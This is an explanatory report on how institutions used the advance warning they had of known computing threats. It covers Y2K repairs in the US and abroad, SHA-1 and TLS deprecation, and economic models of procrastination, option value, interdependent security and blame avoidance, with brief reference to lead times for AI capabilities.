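# Historical evidence on whether institutions use advance warning of a known threat

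## Known threats, lead times and how preparation is measured

Some threats to computer systems come with years of notice. Programmers knew long before 2000 that many computers would misread that year. Cryptographers published a weakness in SHA-1, an algorithm that helped websites prove their identity, twelve years before anyone demonstrated a working attack. Software makers announce in advance when they will stop fixing a product. Governments, companies and the maintainers of shared software therefore had time to prepare, and we can use their records to study how much of that time they used. The same question applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because a few developers may have a powerful capability some months before everyone else does.

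### Lead time, start delay, completion time and remainder

Lead time is the interval between a credible public warning and the date the threat takes effect. Start delay is the part of the lead time that passes before an organisation begins serious work, and completion time is how long the protective work takes once begun. The remainder is the share of systems still unprotected when the deadline passes, together with the speed at which that share then shrinks. An organisation is ready in time only if

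start delay + completion time ≤ lead time.

Suppose a bank learns that 1,200 of its programs will fail in 60 months, and its staff can repair 50 a month. Completion time is 24 months, so the bank can wait 36 months and still finish. If it starts in month 45 it has 15 months left, repairs 750 programs and reaches the deadline with 450 unrepaired. That is a remainder of 37.5 per cent, which takes another nine months to clear. A wrong estimate can do the same damage as a late start. Should the staff manage only 30 repairs a month, completion time rises to 40 months and the last safe starting date moves from month 36 to month 20. (For data that must stay secret for years, the cryptographer Michele Mosca's inequality adds a further term.)

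Outsiders rarely see all four quantities. Public records show hearings, orders and budgets, which give only a rough date for the start of work. Completion time often depends on more than one party. For example, a vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can exploit. The maker can release a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, but it protects nobody until users install it. Engineers call a flaw "patched upstream" once the maker has released the patch, even though users may still have to install it.

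The size of the remainder depends on which systems one counts. In May 1997 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, rated 21 per cent of the mission-critical systems at 24 major departments and agencies as ready for the year 2000. By December 1999 OMB put the figure at 99.9 per cent. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, reports both figures. The remainder was therefore about 0.1 per cent, but only for systems that agencies had classed as critical. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, notes that some organisations had put off repairs to their other systems.

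### Four kinds of warning

The date of the year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was known in advance and could not be postponed. Computer memory was very expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. They expected the problem to disappear as owners replaced their machines and programs, according to the Senate Special Committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Some of those systems were still running decades later, and a computer that read "00" as 1900 could calculate wrongly or stop, as the White House explained in the executive order *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998). OMB told GAO's auditors that the fixed date made Y2K much simpler than computer security, where the technical threat keeps changing, and doubted that the same approach would always work elsewhere. GAO agreed that the problem was unique and finite, but maintained that its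 management lessons, especially the importance of central leadership, applied to other problems.

SHA-1 is a different kind of case, in which the weakness was known but the date of attack was uncertain. It is a hash function, a procedure that reduces any file to a short fingerprint. It is safe for signatures only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. Google's *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (2017) gives the example of two insurance contracts with the same fingerprint but drastically different terms. A system that checks only the fingerprint will accept one in place of the other. Websites relied on SHA-1 in digital certificates, signed files in which a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular site. Browsers check those certificates when they open a connection under TLS (Transport Layer Security), the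 protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website.

In February 2005 word spread of a method by Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) for finding a SHA-1 collision in fewer than 2⁶⁹ operations. Brute force needs about 2⁸⁰, so the new method was some 2,000 times faster. Schneier (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1*, estimated that a machine costing $25 million to $38 million could do the work in 56 hours. He thought ordinary users had no reason to panic but urged everyone to migrate, and quoted the cryptographer Jon Callas: "It's time to walk, but not run, to the fire exits." He could not say when a practical attack would come, only that he expected attacks to improve. They did. The collision that Google and the CWI Institute in Amsterdam announced on 23 February 2017 took about 2⁶³ SHA-1 computations, a sixty-fourth of the 2005 figure.

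Quantum computers pose a threat of this kind to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. Researchers know how a large enough quantum computer would break the methods in common use, but not when anyone will build one.

When the date of an attack is unknown, someone has to set a deadline for preparing, and they can also move it. In a notice of 15 March 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical and to use its successors after 2010 (reproduced in NIST 2022). The outright ban on SHA-1 signatures came only at the end of 2013, according to NIST's *Research Results on SHA-1 Collisions* (2017). Such a deadline carries more weight when it is backed by an enforcing intermediary, meaning a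 party that can cut off anyone who has not made the change. Browser makers can do this to websites. From 9 May 2017, Microsoft released updates that stopped its browsers from loading sites with publicly trusted SHA-1 certificates (Microsoft 2017).

A product's end of support is the date, set and announced by its vendor, after which the vendor issues no more free security patches. The vendor can extend the period or sell further patches. Nothing necessarily breaks on that date, but the risk grows afterwards as attackers find vulnerabilities that the vendor no longer repairs for everyone. An owner who misses the date by a month therefore runs a much smaller risk than one who misses it by five years.

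Some warnings about AI concern a capability that a few developers have or expect to have soon, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities faster than people can patch them. Capability diffusion is the spread of such a capability from those developers to anyone who wants it. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, can spread a capability widely at once, and its developer cannot take the copies back. The head start is the period in which defenders can use the capability before attackers widely can. Nobody publishes the date it ends, and it may be much shorter than the lead time, because a forecast can start the lead time years before the tool exists, while the head start begins only when defenders have the tool.

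### When the warnings came and when officials acted

Dating a "first credible warning" takes some judgement. For Y2K, the usual candidate is "What's the Date?", a 1971 editorial by the American programmer Robert Bemer in the *Honeywell Computer Journal*. Bemer called it the world's first published warning in his list of works, reproduced in the Computer History Museum's *Published Papers of Robert W. Bemer* (2019). The museum's archivists Doran and Lott (2018), in *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers*, also credit him with the first public identification of the problem. He repeated the warning in February 1979 in a much more widely circulated magazine. According to Time's *The History And The Hype*, both pieces were derided.

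Readers scoffed at the editorial, which appeared in a company journal, so it is doubtful as an example of a credible warning. Counting from 1979 instead shortens the lead time by about seven years but barely changes the proportions. Congress held its first hearing on the subject in April 1996, when more than four-fifths of the lead time had passed on either count. GAO added the problem to its list of high-risk areas in February 1997, and the president ordered the creation of a central council on 4 February 1998, 23 months before the deadline. The government aimed to finish the work by March 1999.

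Institutions responded to the attack on SHA-1 at different speeds. NIST issued its notice 13 months after the news of the attack. In November 2013, almost nine years after the news, Microsoft (2013) announced that certificate authorities in its programme could issue no new SHA-1 website certificates after 1 January 2016. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers agree common rules, adopted the same date in October 2014 through *Ballot 118* (2014). More than eleven years later, the Forum's *Ballot SC097* (2026) required issuers to revoke the remaining SHA-1 certificates of subordinate authorities, the intermediate links in the chain of trust, by 15 September 2026. NIST (2022) has allowed federal uses of SHA-1 that do not depend on collision resistance to continue until the end of 2030.

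There was no comparable moment of alarm for old versions of TLS. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, made version 1.2 its recommended version in 2008, and its *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* formally retired the two older versions in March 2021. The IETF's *Abstract of RFC 8996* describes the interval as "sufficient time to transition" for users.

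| Case | First credible warning | Official action | Deadline set | Threat takes effect | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K, US federal government | 1971 (repeated February 1979) | First congressional hearing, April 1996; presidential order, 4 February 1998 | March 1999 | 1 January 2000 | About 28 years (21 from 1979) |
| SHA-1, US federal signatures | February 2005 | NIST notice, 15 March 2006 | End of 2010; outright ban at end of 2013 | First public collision, 23 February 2017 | 12 years |
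| SHA-1, new website certificates | February 2005 | Industry vote, 16 October 2014 | 1 January 2016 | As above | 12 years |
| SHA-1, surviving intermediate certificates | February 2005 | Industry vote, January 2026 | 15 September 2026 | As above | 12 years |
| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | 2008 (successor recommended) | Formal retirement, March 2021 | None beyond the retirement itself | No single date | About 13 years to retirement |

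The ban on SHA-1 in federal signatures preceded the first public collision, announced in 2017, by about three years, and the ban on new SHA-1 certificates preceded it by nearly 14 months. The real margins may have been shorter, because a well-funded government could have found a collision earlier and kept it secret. Vendors publish end-of-support dates for each product, so those dates don't have to be reconstructed. For quantum computers and AI, nobody can yet say when the lead time ends.

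### Judging harm that did not happen

When an organisation repairs its systems and nothing goes wrong, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether the repairs worked or the danger was small. Y2K is the standard example. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimated that the United States spent $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. It knew of hundreds of computer faults after the date change, none of which had caused serious disruption. The senators judged the spending necessary based on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999, which reflected what a careful person could have known beforehand. This is a fair way to judge the decision to spend, but it does not measure how much harm the repairs prevented.

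Some of the committee's own findings fit poorly with its verdict. It had believed that many other countries were behind with their repairs, and it was surprised by how little disruption they had. The senators suggested that outsiders had known little about how far those countries depended on computers, that late starters had worked faster by using the lessons of early ones, and that contingency plans had gone better than expected. Any of these explanations may be true, but the senators offered them after the event. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters also projected that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, would fail. Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the figure to 0.001 per cent, which means the earlier projection was at least 2,000 times too high.

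The record of failures is incomplete. Companies and governments had no incentive to publicise their faults, and 32 countries reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had described many in those countries.

Comparing those who prepared with those who did not is more informative than counting failures. By mid-February 2000, contractors for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 from 872 submitters. Officials told GAO that they had traced most of the claims to providers who had not upgraded their systems. The flaw was therefore real and affected providers who had not fixed it, but the consequence here was a returned claim, which is less serious than the grounded flights and power cuts that officials had feared. The 2017 SHA-1 collision proved that the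 weakness was genuine, but it does not show how many criminals would have paid for a computation that took some 6,500 years of processor time in its first phase alone.

### Which cases reach the historian

Famous cases are a biased sample of warnings. Suppose institutions receive 1,000 warnings, heed 900 and ignore 100, and ten of the ignored ones end in disaster. A historian who studies those ten disasters will find an ignored warning behind each and may well conclude that institutions ignore warnings, even though they heeded 90% of them. Public inquiries have the same bias because governments seldom order an inquiry into a failure that was avoided. Y2K became famous instead for the size of the response, with congressional committees alone holding more than 100 hearings on it within four years. Threats that a few engineers dealt with quietly have left much less to study.

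Hindsight also affects which warnings people remember. Bemer's editorial is remembered because the year 2000 problem turned out to matter, but nobody keeps a list of editorials from 1971 about problems that never arrived. A manager at the time would have seen both kinds and had no sure way to tell them apart. Lead times counted back from the event are therefore probably longer than the time managers had once they could recognise the threat, and some of the apparent start delay is time when they could not yet distinguish the warning from the many others.

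Network scans and counts of machines avoid part of this difficulty, since researchers who scan every reachable website record the sites that changed early as well as those that changed late. But the researchers scanned for SHA-1 and old TLS versions because these were already well-known problems.

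## What theory predicts: delay, justified waiting and over-preparation

Economists and political scientists explain late preparation in several ways, and they disagree about whether it is a mistake. A manager may put off unpleasant work and regret it later. Waiting may be the least expensive option. A firm may gain little from protecting itself while its partners stay exposed, and an official may get no credit for preventing harm. Fear of blame can also lead institutions to keep spending after more preparation would do no good.

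### Present bias

Ask people in February whether they would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April, and nearly all will choose the seven. When 1 April comes, most will put it off. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, use this example to introduce present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the simplest version of their model, a person in period *t* values a stream of costs and benefits *u* as

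u(t) + β × [u(t+1) + u(t+2) + …].

A person with β = 1 is time-consistent and weighs all periods equally. With β = ½, a burden of 10 next week feels like a burden of 5 today.

In their main example, a person must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever the person writes it. A time-consistent person writes it on the first Saturday and misses the film worth 3.

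Now suppose β is one half and the person is naive, meaning unaware that the same bias will return next week. On the first Saturday, writing costs 3 and next week's cost of 5 feels like 2.5, so the person goes to the film. The person makes the same choice on the second Saturday, when the comparison is 5 against 4, and on the third, when it is 8 against 6.5. The person ends up writing on the last Saturday at a cost of 13, having planned on each earlier Saturday to write the following week.

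A person who foresees the bias, whom O'Donoghue and Rabin call sophisticated, reasons backwards. On the third Saturday they would give in and put the report off until the fourth. Waiting on the second Saturday therefore means giving up 13, which feels like 6.5, and that is worse than giving up 5 at once. Because they know they will write the report on the second Saturday, they can safely skip the first.

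An earlier deadline helps the naive writer a great deal. The writer loses 8 if the employer refuses reports after the third Saturday, and 5 if the cut-off is the second Saturday. Even a fine of slightly more than 1, due the week after a missed first Saturday, makes waiting feel worse than writing at once and spares the naive writer a further loss of 10. Announcing a date without attaching a consequence changes nothing in this model. Experimenters have since tried intermediate deadlines on real tasks.

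Present bias can also make people act too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. Saturday is best, but a sophisticated student knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, and so writes a worse paper on Friday. An organisation that starts early may therefore be compensating for its own tendency to delay, so its early start does not prove that the timing was best.

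Large repairs have many stages, and institutions may start a repair without finishing it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, found that naive people may put effort into a project and never complete it, particularly when the later stages take more effort than the early ones. Much computer repair follows this pattern, since listing the affected systems usually takes less effort than fixing and testing them. If only the list has a deadline, many institutions could complete it without finishing the repairs.

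These models describe one person, whereas an organisation has budgets, committees and staff who leave. A manager who would have to pay for repairs from this year's budget, when a successor would get the benefit, will behave much like someone with a low β. But because that manager is not making a mistake about the future, a reminder would do little good, and changing whose budget pays might do more.

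### When waiting is the better choice

Delay can also be rational. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386, because the owner avoids paying $800 for a factory worth $550. The extra $86 is the value of being able to wait. If the factory cost less than $642, the owner should build at once, because the lost year of sales would then matter more than the risk of a bad investment.

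The argument applies when the owner cannot recover the expense but can postpone the decision. Replacing an encryption method meets both conditions, at least for a while. Suppose a firm can do it for $10 million, there is a 40 per cent chance that the threat is real, and the firm will learn the answer in a year. Acting now costs $10 million for certain. Waiting costs $10 million only if the threat is real, or $4 million on average, plus the expected loss from being too late. If being too late would cost $30 million, waiting is cheaper so long as the chance of being too late, given a real threat, is below 50 per cent. If it would cost $300 million, the limit drops to 5 per cent. Two firms with the same information about the threat can therefore be right to make opposite choices if they would lose different amounts by being too late.

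Falling repair costs are another reason to wait, even when everyone knows the deadline. The bank in the earlier example must repair 1,200 programs in 60 months and can manage 50 a month. If a repair costs $1,000 today, better tools cut the price by 15 per cent a year, and the bank pays the price that holds when it starts, then waiting the full 36 months saves about $463,000 of its $1.2 million bill. But if its staff can manage only 30 repairs a month, it will reach the deadline with 480 programs unrepaired. If there is a one-in-four chance of that, waiting is worthwhile only if an unrepaired program causes less than about $3,860 of damage on average. The case for waiting therefore depends mostly on how well the bank can predict how long its repairs will take.

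Because the Y2K date was known, uncertainty about timing could not justify delay, but uncertainty about which systems would fail could have, as could the prospect of cheaper repair methods. The Senate committee suggested that late starters worked faster because they used the lessons of early ones. If so, waiting had a real benefit. Schneier advised migrating from SHA-1 without panic, which suited a threat that was getting worse but was not yet practical.

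Gordon and colleagues applied this reasoning to security budgets and proposed that a firm spend part of its money immediately and hold the rest until a breach shows where it is needed. Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags (2017), in *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment*, recount the argument and note that if firms think this way, their actual spending, as opposed to their budgets, should follow breaches. They also point out that Gordon and colleagues did not derive an optimal rule and ignored that attacks recur. Another weakness is that the firm must be able to survive the first breach. Waiting for an incident makes sense for a flaw that attackers exploit one firm at a time, but much less when thousands of systems will fail at once.

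Sharing information about vulnerabilities should shorten the wait, because a firm that already knows the risk learns less by delaying.

### Why one firm's protection depends on its partners

Sometimes a firm cannot buy safety for itself. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, show this with two airlines, each deciding whether to screen its passengers' bags for bombs. An airline that does not screen has a 20 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000 from its own bags. If its partner does not screen, there is also a 10 per cent chance that a bomb will arrive in a transferred bag, which nobody has time to check. The probabilities are deliberately unrealistic to keep the arithmetic simple. Screening costs 185. The expected cost to one airline is then:

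| This airline's choice | Partner screens | Partner does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | 185 | 285 |
| Does not screen | 200 | 280 |

If the partner screens, an airline saves 15 by screening too. If the partner does not, screening leaves the airline 5 worse off, because it pays 185 and can still lose a plane to a bag the partner did not screen. An airline should therefore pay up to 200 for screening if its partner screens, but only up to 180 if its partner does not. At any price between those figures, two outcomes are stable: both airlines screen, or neither does. Both would prefer to screen, at a cost of 185 each instead of 280, but neither wants to go first.

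In this case, a fine of just over 5 on airlines that don't screen would be enough to make screening worthwhile whatever the partner did. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could achieve the same by letting its members refuse bags from airlines that don't screen. Browser makers later did something similar when they refused SHA-1 certificates. The problem would be harder if screening cost 250. Both airlines would still be better off if both screened, but each would prefer to leave it to the other, so a promise from one would not persuade the other to screen. Making an airline pay for the damage it causes its partner would work, since screening would then be worth up to 300 to it.

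On a computer network, the problem gets worse as more machines are linked, because a virus on one can infect all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. With the same probabilities and the same loss, screening is worth about 181 to one of ten airlines when the other nine do nothing, while protection is worth about 77 to the owner of one of ten linked computers. It is worth about 1 to the owner of one of fifty, and the value approaches zero as the network grows.

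That result assumes that protection blocks attacks from outside but not from an infected neighbour. A patch usually removes the flaw wherever the attack comes from, so it keeps much more of its value when neighbours are infected. The model fits shared data and services more closely. The misdated claims that reached Medicare's contractors in 2000 were a mild example of the problem.

Other people's protection can also reduce the need for one's own. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of vaccination. If everyone else is immune and the disease has no outside source, the last person has no reason to get the vaccine, so a few stragglers may rationally stay unprotected. In the airline model, by contrast, stragglers protect themselves once enough others have done so. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to firms that differ from one another and sets out the conditions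 under which a change by some firms leads the rest to follow. Such a change could plausibly begin with a large firm that has many partners.

### Blame, credit and votes

Governments may also delay to avoid blame. Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. The strategies Weaver lists include keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat and passing the decision to someone else.

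The argument implies that officials may neglect a known threat or over-prepare for it, depending on how much attention it gets. While few people are paying attention, officials have to defend any spending on repairs but are safe if they ignore the problem. Once the threat is in the news, doing nothing puts them at risk. Suppose a repair costs $1 million and removes a 0.5 per cent chance of a $20 million failure. The expected saving is only $100,000, but an official who pays nothing personally for the repair and could lose their job over the failure will still order it. The economist John Quiggin has attributed much of the spending on Y2K to such incentives.

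Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward preparation. They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 for almost every US county with records of disaster damage and of federal spending on preparedness and relief. They used regressions to compare each county with itself over time, controlling for national swings, disaster damage and the county's previous vote for the president's party.

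Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the president's party's share of the vote, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. Federal spending matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

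Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. The standard error of the underlying estimate implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the four-year figure. The $15 figure, which people often repeat without its uncertainty, also depends on assumed interest and depreciation rates. Both figures are averages for past projects, so the next project might return less.

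The paper's evidence for short-sighted voters is weak, despite its title. If voters simply forgot earlier spending, money spent in the last year before an election should have counted for more, but the results were similar. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. They did reward relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but did not detectably reward relief spent on collective needs, such as clearing debris. Repairs to government computers are also a collective good, so on this evidence they would win few votes, whether made before or after a failure.

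The main challenge comes from *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. Of these, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Extra spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief. A second survey in 2023, when the Covid-19 pandemic was less prominent, again found a strong preference for prevention. Real votes gave some support, although there were only 11 relevant referendums. Voters approved 82 per cent of the state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots, against 75 per cent of all referendums that reached the ballot this way.

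The two sets of findings can both be true. Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had spent, whereas real voters hear a lot about relief after a flood and very little about a new flood wall. This would mean that voters want preparation but seldom notice it. Politicians may also misread voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which legislators typically assumed that the public cared more about relief. Even informed voters may not be enough to secure adequate prevention. In the formal model in Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019), voters don't know politicians' motives, though politicians know their own. Fully rational voters then re-elect incumbents at very high rates, even though they know those incumbents spend too little on prevention.

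### Telling the explanations apart

A rush of work just before a deadline fits almost all of these accounts, so other signs are more useful for telling them apart.

| Explanation | When work starts | Effect of a deadline | What remains or looks odd afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive present bias | Late, even when the job is long | Earlier deadlines with penalties bring work forward | Half-finished projects, especially large ones |
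| Justified waiting | Earlier for long jobs, later for short ones; soon after informative news | Little, unless missing it costs something | A small remainder, mostly of low-value systems |
| Interdependent security | In groups, once important partners commit | A rule that binds everyone moves the whole group | Clusters of exposed organisations that deal with one another |
| Blame avoidance | After publicity, hearings or audits | A surge of visible activity | Heavy spending on minor risks, neglect of risks nobody is watching |

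Comparing when organisations start with how long the job will take is the best way to tell procrastination from a sensible wait. An organisation that is deliberately waiting works back from the deadline, so a bank with four years of repairs should start well before one with six months. If both start in the final year, careful planning doesn't explain the timing. A lot of unfinished work at the deadline is weaker evidence of the same problem, because an organisation can plan well and still misjudge how fast its staff will work.

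Who acts first, and when, can also help distinguish between explanations for delay. If the first to act are those with the most to lose or the longest preparations to complete, the value of waiting adequately explains the pattern. If they are large firms and their suppliers follow within months, interdependence is a more likely explanation. Officials who fear blame would be expected to act when a newspaper or an auditor takes up the subject, even if the threat has not changed.

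Spending more than was needed is the hardest sign to interpret. A $1 million precaution is worth buying to avoid a one-in-twenty chance of losing $50 million, even though 19 in 20 buyers would have lost nothing without it. Stronger evidence of over-preparation would be that an organisation kept repairing systems after tests had shown them to be safe, or that similar organisations did far less and suffered no more harm.

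## Year 2000 repairs: comparing countries and organisations that prepared differently

The American government and large American firms spent heavily on Year 2000 repairs, while Italy, much of Eastern Europe and many small firms did little. Almost all in both groups came through 1 January 2000 without serious disruption. The economist John Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted, but many of the officials and programmers who did the work disagree.

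### The fault and its repairs

A program that stores years as two digits can go wrong when it works with dates on both sides of 2000. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem gave the example of 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005, a period of seven years. A program that subtracts 98 from 05 gets −93, and if it ignores the minus sign it gets 93. It would then charge simple interest of $4,650 on a $1,000 loan at 5 per cent, when the correct amount is $350. Some programs that only compared dates also went wrong, treating credit cards that expired in 2000 or later as if they had expired almost a century earlier.

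Storing years as two digits instead of four had once saved real money. Memory for a large IBM computer of the early 1960s cost about $1 a byte, and each digit took one byte, so leaving the "19" off 1,000 dates saved about $2,000. By the late 1990s a dollar bought a million bytes, but programmers had kept the short form because new programs had to exchange data with old ones.

The most thorough repair was to expand every year to four digits, which meant changing the stored data and every program that read them. A quicker repair, called windowing, left the data unchanged and added a rule for guessing the century. In The Conversation's example, a program reads 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. This works only until the program has to handle a date after 2050, and it can fail sooner if two systems use different cut-offs. If one system changes century after 50 and another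 after 30, the first will read "40" as 2040 and the second as 1940. When the fault was in a chip, the owner usually had to replace the equipment. Some organisations set their computers' clocks back, which only delayed the problem.

Most of these repairs were simple, but there were a great many of them. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) quotes Kevin Schick of the research firm Gartner, who called the work "not rocket science" but the largest project that computer departments had ever undertaken. By one estimate, 36 million programs in more than 500 programming languages needed checking. The repairs also introduced new faults. *A Tale of Two Thousands*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how a faulty Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for almost three hours. The Pentagon did not restore full service until 3 January.

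### How the US government used its lead time

In July 1996, three months after the first congressional hearing on the Year 2000 problem, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked President Clinton for a special commission but did not get one. Senator Robert Bennett asked for a national coordinator in November 1997. In February 1998, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion by Executive Order 13073, with John Koskinen as its chairman. The order also made each agency head responsible for giving the work the highest priority.

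In OMB's first progress report, in mid-1997, no agency admitted to being behind schedule (Ferris, *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule*, 1997). For its next report, OMB assessed the agencies itself and found that only 8 of the 24 were making sufficient progress. It had concerns about 12 and saw too little evidence of progress at the other 4, according to GAO.

The table below gives the share of mission-critical systems that agencies reported as ready. Most figures come from OMB's quarterly reports, including the *5th* (1998) and *11th* (1999). The figure for the government's own deadline, the end of March 1999, comes from GAO (1999), and the September figure comes from Computerworld.

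| Date | Full months left | Systems ready | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 31 | 21% | Ferris |
| November 1997 | 25 | 27% | White House |
| February 1998 | 22 | 35% | OMB |
| May 1998 | 19 | 40% | OMB |
| August 1998 | 16 | 50% | White House |
| February 1999 | 10 | 79% | OMB |
| End of March 1999 | 9 | 92% | GAO |
| May 1999 | 7 | 93% | OMB |
| September 1999 (without the Defense Department) | 3 | 97% | Computerworld |
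| December 1999 | 0 | 99.9% | OMB |

In March 1998, auditors warned in GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998) that agencies would not fix every mission-critical system in time at their current pace. The share of these systems that were fixed had risen by 14 percentage points in nine months. At that rate, agencies would have finished in the summer of 2001. The share rose about twice as fast from May 1998 to the end of 1999.

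Several things changed at around the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The president's council began to meet every month, and OMB made lagging agencies report monthly. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money. A House subcommittee graded the agencies on public report cards and gave the government a D overall in August 1998 and again that autumn. Energy Department officials said the grades got their senior managers' attention, as theories of blame avoidance would predict.

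OMB also brought forward its deadline for finishing the work from November to March 1999. Only 13 of the 24 agencies met the new date. Eight per cent of systems were late, and agencies were still working on a few of them in mid-December. If the agencies had missed the original November deadline by as much, they would have been repairing some critical systems well into 2000.

Much of the jump from 79 to 92 per cent in the seven weeks before the March deadline came from work agencies had done earlier, because OMB counted a system as ready only after its owners had tested it and put it back into use. By mid-February, agencies had already rewritten 96 per cent of the systems under repair but had fully installed only 76 per cent (OMB, 1999).

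Part of the improvement came from agencies cutting their lists of mission-critical systems from 8,589 in late 1997 to 6,175 two years later. They had retired some systems, and senior managers had decided that others were not critical. The 6,167 systems ready in December 1999 equalled 72 per cent of the 1997 total. That percentage understates readiness, however, because agencies also reported that more than 97 per cent of their less important systems were ready.

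Spending gives a better idea of when serious work began. By the end of September 1997, with 27 months left, agencies had spent about $880 million, or 10 per cent of their eventual total. They spent another 81 per cent in the following two years.

### What the repairs cost

In mid-1997 the agencies expected to spend $2.8 billion. Their estimate reached $6.4 billion in November 1998, according to Route Fifty's *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (1998), and $8.05 billion by June 1999, according to Route Fifty's *Y2K grades rise, but some systems not ready* (1999). By December it was $8.38 billion, about three times the first estimate. Large companies also underestimated their costs. AT&T raised its estimate from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's from $8 million to $30 million.

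The federal total is the best-documented Y2K figure. It covers finding faults, repairing and testing systems, planning for failures and fixing other equipment such as heating. It leaves out upgrades that agencies would have made anyway and the federal share of the cost of repairing state systems.

Estimates for whole countries are much rougher. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem collected several, and those for the United States differ by a factor of two or more.

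| Who made the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Capers Jones, before the event | – | Over $1,600 billion, including over $300 billion for lawsuits and damages |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | $600 billion, before the event |
| International Data Corporation | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Commerce Department | About $100 billion | – |
| A Newsweek journalist | – | $500 billion |

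Many organisations estimated their repair costs at $1 per line of program code. This became a poor guide as prices fell. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations with money from the World Bank, reported that repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 a line in 1996. Forecasters expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 by 1998, but it fell to a few cents because automatic tools became fast and accurate. At three cents a line, repairing an accounting program of 500,000 lines would cost $15,000, compared with $500,000 at $1 a line.

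Another difficulty is deciding what to count as a Year 2000 cost. The Commerce Department noted that some firms had only bought new computers earlier than they otherwise would have. In Australia the official estimate for the whole economy was A$12 billion, but the federal government's programme cost A$544 million, less than a twentieth of that. Quiggin suspects that the national figure is too high, since the federal government is a large part of the economy and checked its systems more thoroughly than most.

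### Countries and firms that did little

Italy was the most criticised of the rich countries. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italian organisations repaired only critical systems, and many foreign specialists thought even that work inadequate. Quiggin (2005) adds in *The Y2K scare* that Eastern Europe and poorer countries almost entirely ignored the problem. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British private-sector body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The US government allowed embassy staff to leave Russia, Belarus, Moldova and Ukraine.

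The Senate committee's list of incidents includes several computer problems in Italy: failures in court systems in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari that accidentally erased its data for 1999, and problems in 20 small-town governments. These were far less serious than the travel warnings had suggested. The list also includes two more serious incidents further east. A system failure at a Ukrainian nuclear plant cut power generation by 45 per cent, and a boiler pump failure in the Russian far east left 8,900 people without heat. The committee compiled the list from news services and other sources, and could not verify each incident or confirm that Y2K had caused it.

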